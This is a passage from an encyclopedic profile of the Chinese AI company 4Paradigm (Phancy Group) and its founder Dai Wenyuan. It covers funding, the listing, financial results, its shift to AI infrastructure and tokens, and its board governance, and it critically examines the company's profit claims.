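The funding rounds total about US$1.05 billion, two-thirds of it from Series D. Zhang describes an earlier "angel" investment from Sequoia Capital China and estimates it at 5 million yuan, but the first round listed in the prospectus is Series A. Zhang also puts the valuation after Series B at just over 600 million yuan, about a fifth of the figure in the prospectus.

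Caixin's *AI Specialist Cashes In on Demand From Banks* (2018) reports that Agricultural Bank of China and Bank of Communications joined Series C, after ICBC, China Construction Bank and Bank of China had already invested. All five were then among the country's largest state-owned banks, so Bank A was very likely an investor as well as a customer. Zhang worried in 2018 that regulators might stop banks from using outside suppliers, which would have been a disaster for 4Paradigm. The company became less exposed to that risk as finance customers' share of revenue fell from 31% in 2020 to 17% in 2022.

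### Failed applications and the Entity List

4Paradigm first applied to list in Hong Kong in 2021. Lau writes in *Four Paradigm IPO* that the exchange rejected that application and the next two. They may instead have lapsed, as Hong Kong applications do if a company does not complete the process within six months. In *Tech unicorn Fourth Paradigm relaunches IPO, riding AI wave*, Chan says only that the company "stumbled" in all three.

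The delay put pressure on Dai because nearly all the investors had suspended their right to exit on condition that 4Paradigm listed by January 2023. On 15 January, the day before they would have regained that right, they agreed to extend the deadline to 30 December.

The US Commerce Department added a 4Paradigm company to its Entity List, effective 2 March 2023. Chan identifies it as 4Paradigm Technology Co. Ltd., a core subsidiary. American exporters need a licence to sell certain goods, software and technology to organisations on the list. Neither Chan nor Lau reports the department's reasons. 4Paradigm said in its prospectus that "out of an abundance of caution" it would assume the restrictions covered every entity at the listed address until it received clarification.

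Goldman Sachs withdrew as sponsor (the bank that vouches for a listing application), and the Chinese investment bank CICC took over. 4Paradigm applied for the fourth time in April. Lau argues that the American blacklisting helped, because Beijing was encouraging listings by technology companies under US pressure. That may have sped up approval, but 4Paradigm had to try again in 2023 anyway because of the investors' deadline.

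Dai also took on a large personal obligation to three Series D investors, who had together invested about US$200 million. On 6 September 2023 he agreed that they could make him buy their shares if 4Paradigm did not also list in mainland China, at a valuation of at least US$7.5 billion, within three years of the Hong Kong listing. He would pay roughly what they had paid, plus interest. The agreement covers only shares that they cannot trade in Hong Kong. With some exceptions, it also bars Dai from selling his own shares in the meantime without their approval.

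### The listing

4Paradigm listed on 28 September 2023, selling 18,396,000 shares at HK$55.60 each, the bottom of its price range. It raised about HK$835.5 million after costs. Small investors in Hong Kong oversubscribed their part of the offer about 11.4 times, but the much larger international part was oversubscribed only about 1.57 times. Fourth Paradigm (2023) announced that day that the shares had opened at HK$63.10, up 13.49%, which valued the company at HK$29.3 billion.

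The offer price valued 4Paradigm at HK$25.8 billion, or US$3.3 billion, according to Caixin's *AI Startup 4Paradigm Aims to Raise $113 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2023). That was about half the value Chan had calculated in the spring using the price-to-sales ratio of SenseTime, another Chinese AI company. The Series D investors had paid the equivalent of about HK$55.50 a share nearly three years earlier, so they had made almost nothing at the offer price.

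### Results for 2021 and 2022, and investors' doubts

4Paradigm was growing quickly and losing a lot of money. The figures are in millions of yuan.

| | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 2,018.4 | 3,082.6 |
| Gross profit | 953.5 | 1,486.6 |
| Research and development | 1,249.5 | 1,650.0 |
| Net loss | 1,802.1 | 1,653.4 |
| Adjusted net loss | 559.1 | 504.3 |

The adjusted loss excludes the cost of shares given to staff, listing costs, and interest on the liability created by investors' exit rights. Excluding the interest, which came to 671 million yuan in 2022, is reasonable because it was an accounting charge that used no cash. It is more generous to exclude staff shares, since they are a form of pay and dilute the other shareholders.

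Chan was more concerned about payments to outside contractors. In 2022, these "technical service fees" made up nearly half the cost of sales and nearly three-quarters of research and development spending. In total, the fees equalled almost two-thirds of revenue. The company said that customers in wind power, telecoms and manufacturing wanted customised AI, and that the work was labour-intensive but not especially complicated. This explanation was awkward because 4Paradigm's main selling point was saving labour on AI projects. Customers were also slow to pay, and owed the company 1.49 billion yuan at the end of 2022, nearly twice as much as a year earlier.

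In the prospectus, 4Paradigm's main answer to these doubts was a plan to win more customers, sell more to existing ones and reduce costs relative to revenue as its products became more standardised. It warned, however, that losses might continue in 2023. Average revenue per large corporate customer had risen from 13.7 million to 17.9 million yuan in 2022. In his statement on listing day, Dai promised to "further consolidate our technical barriers and enhance our commercialization capabilities", but gave no date for making a profit.

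### Honours

4Paradigm credits Dai with four honours besides his ICPC title, and gives no years for any of them:

- *MIT Technology Review*'s Innovators Under 35 (China)
- *Fortune*'s 40 Under 40
- the China Youth May Fourth Medal, which the Communist Youth League and the All-China Youth Federation award
- First Prize in the Wu Wenjun Artificial Intelligence Science and Technology Award, which the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence runs

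According to the prospectus, the company won the Wu Wenjun prize in December 2016. The website credits the prize to Dai in his entry and to the Sage Platform in the entry for Hu Shiwei, who led the team that built the platform. Most likely the prize was for the platform and Dai shared in it as head of the company.

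## Large models, a new company name and Dai's present role, 2023 to 2026

4Paradigm released SageGPT (式说) in February 2023, seven months before the company listed. SageGPT is a large model, a very large neural network trained on broad data and used for many tasks. It had reached version 4.0 by March 2024, according to *第四范式财报放盈利前景 定位AI时代Salesforce* (吕, 2024), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Alongside version 3.0, the company introduced AIGS ("AI-generated software"), a strategy of using generative AI to build business software faster. The article dates version 3.0 to April 2022, almost certainly a mistake for April 2023.

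### Business software and industry models

On the company's results call in March 2024, Dai described 4Paradigm as an enterprise software company remade with AI. He argued that the job of such companies is to bring each new generation of technology to businesses, and that AI was the latest. The AIGS business brought in a little over 400 million yuan in 2023, about a tenth of revenue. 吕 reports that SageGPT had made software development more than 30% more efficient, but does not say who measured this or how.

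Dai explained large models much as he had explained machine learning to banks in 2019. He told Yicai he saw no clear line between "AI 1.0" and "AI 2.0", and that AI had simply moved from backstage to the front. In both periods the aim was to build bigger models that found more patterns in a field. A language model finds patterns that predict the next character, and the more it finds, the better it writes. He compared this to a person who reads medical check-up reports every day and gradually learns to interpret them.

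The comparison leaves out that a large language model can do many tasks nobody specifically trained it for, whereas Bank A's fraud model learned one task from the bank's own records. A general model from another company can therefore compete with an industry model in a way that another bank's fraud model could not.

Dai argued for industry models mainly on cost. He accepted that a model with unlimited size and data might reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). But he thought a business should choose models the way it chooses employees, and it doesn't fill every job with someone who can do everything, because that would cost too much. He nevertheless said that 4Paradigm was pursuing AGI. It would build up SageGPT's abilities one industry at a time until they amounted to AGI, and cut the model down for particular uses.

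Two years later, the company saw the problem differently. Phancy Group's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) argues that businesses needed models a decade ago, but that large models are now "increasingly abundant" and the difficulty is managing computing power and running different models efficiently. The announcement lists SageAIGS among the company's core products, but not SageGPT.

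### Running models on Chinese chips

4Paradigm launched ModelHub XC, its main product for running models on Chinese chips, on 22 September 2025. Developers write most large models for Nvidia's chips and software. To run one on a chip from Huawei or Cambricon, engineers have to replace or rewrite many low-level operations, then test the result. ModelHub XC adapts the architecture that many models share, so it can process them in batches instead of one at a time.

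In his chairman's statement in Phancy Group's 2025 annual report, Dai gives a commercial reason for this work: state-owned companies and banks want to replace imported technology with Chinese products. The company also has its own reason, because the US Entity List restricts what it can buy from American suppliers.

It is hard to tell how fast the work has gone. According to the chairman's statement, more than 30,000 models had been adapted. The statement describes a target of around 100,000 as already achieved in one place and as planned within six months in another. By August 2026 the company was reporting over 200,000 combinations of model and chip, a different measure in which one model that runs on six chips counts six times.

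A second product, HAMi vGPU, lets several programs share a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models. Without HAMi, a program often occupies a whole GPU even if it needs only a quarter of one. HAMi can divide a GPU's computing power into slices as small as 1% and assign each program its own share of the memory. According to 每经网's *范式智能（06682.HK）战略升级见成效* (2026), this raises GPU use from an industry average below 30% to between 70% and 90%. The article appeared in a promotional column, so those figures may be unreliable. If a GPU costs the same per hour however busy it is, raising its use from 30% to 75% would cut the cost of each unit of work by 60%.

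### The new name and the February share fall

每经网 also links the name change to the company's change of strategy, explaining that the new name was meant to show its commitment to becoming an AI infrastructure company. On 20 January 2026, the Chinese stock name changed from 第四範式 to 範式智能, dropping the word "fourth", and the English stock name changed from FOURTH PARADIGM to PHANCY.

A month later the shares fell amid speculation that large language models would disrupt software companies. Reuters' *Phancy Group Clarifies Market Speculation as Shares Slide* reports the company's reply that it mainly benefited from demand for computing power, which had brought in 83.9% of revenue in the first nine months of 2025, compared with 16.1% from software services.

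That is very different from Dai's description of the company in March 2024 as an enterprise software company. But the label had changed faster than the business. In November 2025 DoNews, a Chinese technology news site, had given the same 83.9% as the Sage AI platform's share.

The accounts do support the company's point about computing power. In the first half of 2026, the company spent 2.13 billion yuan, equal to 57% of its revenue, on the finished goods it sold, mainly hardware from other suppliers.

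### Private platforms, tokens and payment by result

4Paradigm now divides its business into three parts. The figures are in millions of yuan. The nine-month figure for Agentic AI is total revenue minus revenue from the other two businesses.

| Business | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 | First nine months of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Platform | 4,965.4 | 6,552.2 | 3,087.7 | 5,392 |
| API | 34.9 | 79.9 | 463.9 | 1,014 |
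| Agentic AI | 260.4 | 503.2 | 213.7 | about 341 |

The AI Platform business sells systems, including Sage, HAMi and ModelHub, that customers mostly run privately. Its orders on hand rose from 7 billion yuan at the end of June 2026 to about 9 billion at the end of September.

The API business gives customers access to models that run on 4Paradigm's computing power. An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's software send a request to a model and receive the answer. Customers pay by the token, a small unit of text or other data that a model processes. The company calls this operation a "Token Factory".

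Dai expects AI agents to drive demand because an agent carries out many steps on its own, while a chatbot answers one question. In his chairman's statement, he describes token use per task rising from hundreds to millions. At an illustrative price of 2 yuan per million tokens, a 500-token answer would cost 0.001 yuan, and an agent task using 2 million tokens would cost 4 yuan.

So far Dai has been right about demand. In the first half of 2026, API revenue was 9.6 times its level a year earlier, and token use was about 7.2 times as high. Revenue per token therefore rose by about a third, perhaps because customers moved to more expensive models or to uses such as video.

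The growth needs a lot of capital. In the first half of 2026, the company's borrowings rose from 202 million yuan to 1.66 billion, and the value of its property and equipment rose from 291 million to 1.66 billion. In August a subsidiary agreed to sell servers and accessories for 692 million yuan and lease them back over five years. 4Paradigm also raised about HK$4.3 billion in total from three sales of new shares between February 2025 and April 2026. All three were priced below the listing price of HK$55.60, with the last at HK$40.36.

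In the Agentic AI business, 4Paradigm takes a share of the money its agents make or save for a customer. The main market is electricity trading. For a wind farm, the software forecasts output and plans sales, which can reduce the charges for delivering more or less power than planned. For a battery operator, it chooses when to charge and discharge. Dai expected strong growth here in 2026, but revenue rose only 4.9% in the first half, after growing 93.2% in 2025.

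### "Everyone for AI" and the Phai models

In November 2026 4Paradigm adopted the slogan "Everyone for AI" to mark its twelfth anniversary. It had used "AI for Everyone" until then, and in August had told investors that this direction "remains unchanged".

Dai explains the new slogan in 範式 (2026), the company's release of 20 November. He says the company worked for twelve years to get more people using AI, and now wants to bring more people and organisations together to improve AI itself, so that it serves the public and improves people's lives. His business reason is that customers still need more capable models, but now also need to manage computing power and models well enough for AI to work efficiently and reliably. He concludes that the next stage depends on better infrastructure.

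In practice, this looks more like a continuation of the 2025 strategy than a new one. The company had recently launched ModelSphere, which adapts models, speeds them up and manages token use. It also went back to releasing models under its own name, with two in November:

- Phai-A1 is a language model for coding and AI assistants. It can take in a million tokens at once and can run on a personal computer.
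- Phai-M1 generates video for live-action productions and short AI dramas, with an emphasis on picture quality and on matching sound to image.

4Paradigm trained Phai-A1 on an unnamed Chinese computing platform. According to the release, the training ran from post-training to reinforcement learning. Those stages refine a model already trained on a large body of text, so 4Paradigm may have started from another developer's model. It gives no benchmark scores for either model.

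Accounts also differ on whether outsiders can download them. RFID世界网's *AI企业前三季67亿营收90亿订单* (2026) reports that 4Paradigm released both as open source on 18 November. But on 20 November the company was still saying it planned to release the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) soon, and its own account is safer to rely on.

### Growth and the question of profit

Revenue has grown every year since the listing, and losses shrank until the company reported a profit for the first half of 2026. Amounts are in millions of yuan.

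| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 | First nine months of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,204.1 | 5,260.7 | 7,135.3 | 3,765.3 | 6,747 |
| Gross margin | 47.1% | 42.7% | 34.8% | 32.8% | 33.5% |
| Operating profit or loss | −545.4 | −355.1 | −133.5 | 136.4 | – |
| Net profit or loss | −920.6 | −296.3 | −37.8 | 128.3 | – |

Revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was 53.3% higher than a year earlier. 範式 reports a large increase in operating profit for the period, but gives no figure for it or for net profit.

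4Paradigm lost 37.8 million yuan in 2025, although Dai's chairman's statement reports the company's "first full-year profit". Minority shareholders in its subsidiaries bore 11.5 million of the loss, leaving 26.3 million for 4Paradigm's own shareholders. Dai's claim is true only of the adjusted profit attributable to owners, which adds back 44.1 million yuan of share-based pay and comes to 17.8 million.

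The profit for the first half of 2026 includes 449.7 million yuan of "other gains", mainly increases in the value of 4Paradigm's investments in other companies. Without them, the company would have had an operating loss of 313.3 million yuan instead of an operating profit of 136.4 million. The loss on the same basis a year earlier was 122.5 million.

That larger loss included a charge of 233.5 million yuan for bills that customers might not pay. If the charge is also excluded, the operating loss narrowed from 136.9 million yuan to 79.7 million. Ignoring the charge altogether would be generous, because late payment was already a problem before the listing. At the end of June 2026, customers owed 859 million yuan on invoices more than a year old, although the company normally gives them at most 90 days to pay. In November the company said it was collecting payments much faster.

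### Criticism of losses and departures

The losses have drawn criticism since the listing. DoNews argued in an October 2023 headline that even large models could not solve 4Paradigm's profit problem. Another headline, in November 2024, put its losses at 2.7 billion yuan over more than two years and compared its executive turnover to a revolving lantern. That total must include losses from before the listing, which had taken place only fourteen months earlier. A third headline that month criticised the company's slowing growth. This was fair at the time, since revenue growth fell from 53% in 2022 to 25% in 2024, but it has picked up since.

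Dai's statement for 2025 addresses the point about losses by noting that they had narrowed every year. The company has also given reasons for individual departures. Phancy Group's *Proposed Amendments to the Articles of Association* (2026) announced on 26 May that Yu Zhonghao had resigned as executive director, vice chairman and senior vice president. It attributed this to an "adjustment" of work arrangements and said that Yu had no disagreement with the board and would keep other positions at the company.

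On the same day, 4Paradigm abolished the post of chief financial officer, which Liu Nan had held since joining in 2024. The company cited company law and a wish to clarify its governance structure. Liu stayed on as secretary to the board, and Shen Zhuo, a vice president in the finance department, took charge of finance.

Most departures in the recent filings were from finance, administration and the board. A joint company secretary resigned in January 2026 after a year, and an independent director left in December 2025 after less than six months. The technical leadership has been much more stable. Chen Yuqiang and Hu Shiwei have been with Dai since March 2015, and Hu became president in January 2024.

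### AI risk and jobs

In his chairman's statement, Dai makes a brief commitment to "advance responsible AI" by working with suppliers and the rest of the industry, but he does not explain what this would involve. The annual report lists flawed or misused AI as a business risk because it could damage the company's reputation and society's acceptance of AI. As a more practical safeguard, 4Paradigm's product PhanClaw checks whether a user or agent has permission to call a model and logs each call so that the customer can trace what happened.

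In its interim announcement, which Dai signed, the company describes AI agents as "digital employees" for its research and development teams and reports that each developer produced about twice as much code per unit of time in the first half of 2026 as in 2025. Its total workforce fell from 967 at the end of 2024 to 541 in June 2026, but the announcement does not attribute the reduction to AI.

Outside suppliers also help explain how so few people support so much research. 4Paradigm spent 1.21 billion yuan on research and development in the first half of 2026, while its entire staff cost 138 million, so at least 89% of the research spending went on something other than its own employees. Cloud and technical services bought from other companies were by far its largest expense after the goods it resold.

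### Dai's posts and shareholding

Dai remains chairman, chief executive and general manager. When Yu resigned on 26 May 2026, Dai replaced him as an authorised representative, one of the people who handle the company's communication with the stock exchange. Chen is now the only other executive director.

At the end of 2025 Dai owned 20.43% of the company directly and controlled another 12.36% through two partnerships, for a total of about 32.8%. Other partners have a financial interest in the partnerships' shares, so his own financial stake is smaller than the share he controls. The new shares issued in April 2026 would have reduced the total to about 30.5% if he neither bought nor sold any. In August the company still described him as its ultimate controlling shareholder.

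In 2023 Dai promised to buy shares from three investors if 4Paradigm did not list in mainland China by 28 September 2026, and this promise may also have become a personal liability. As of March, the company had registered for the preparatory stage of a Shenzhen listing but had not applied to list. In April its Hong Kong share price valued it at about US$3 billion, well below the agreed minimum of US$7.5 billion. The company seems to have missed the deadline, since its November release gives only a Hong Kong stock code. Neither that release nor the interim announcement mentions a purchase by Dai.

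Under Hong Kong's corporate governance code, listed companies should have different people as chairman and chief executive, or explain why they do not. 4Paradigm's board argues that Dai's experience and knowledge of the business make him the best person to identify strategic opportunities. It also believes that combining the posts unifies leadership, makes planning more efficient and helps information pass between management and the board.

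The board says this does not upset the balance of power and has promised to keep the arrangement under review. Four of its ten members are independent directors, though one, Pan Jialin, was a consultant to 4Paradigm until October 2024. Dai also chairs the committee that nominates directors.
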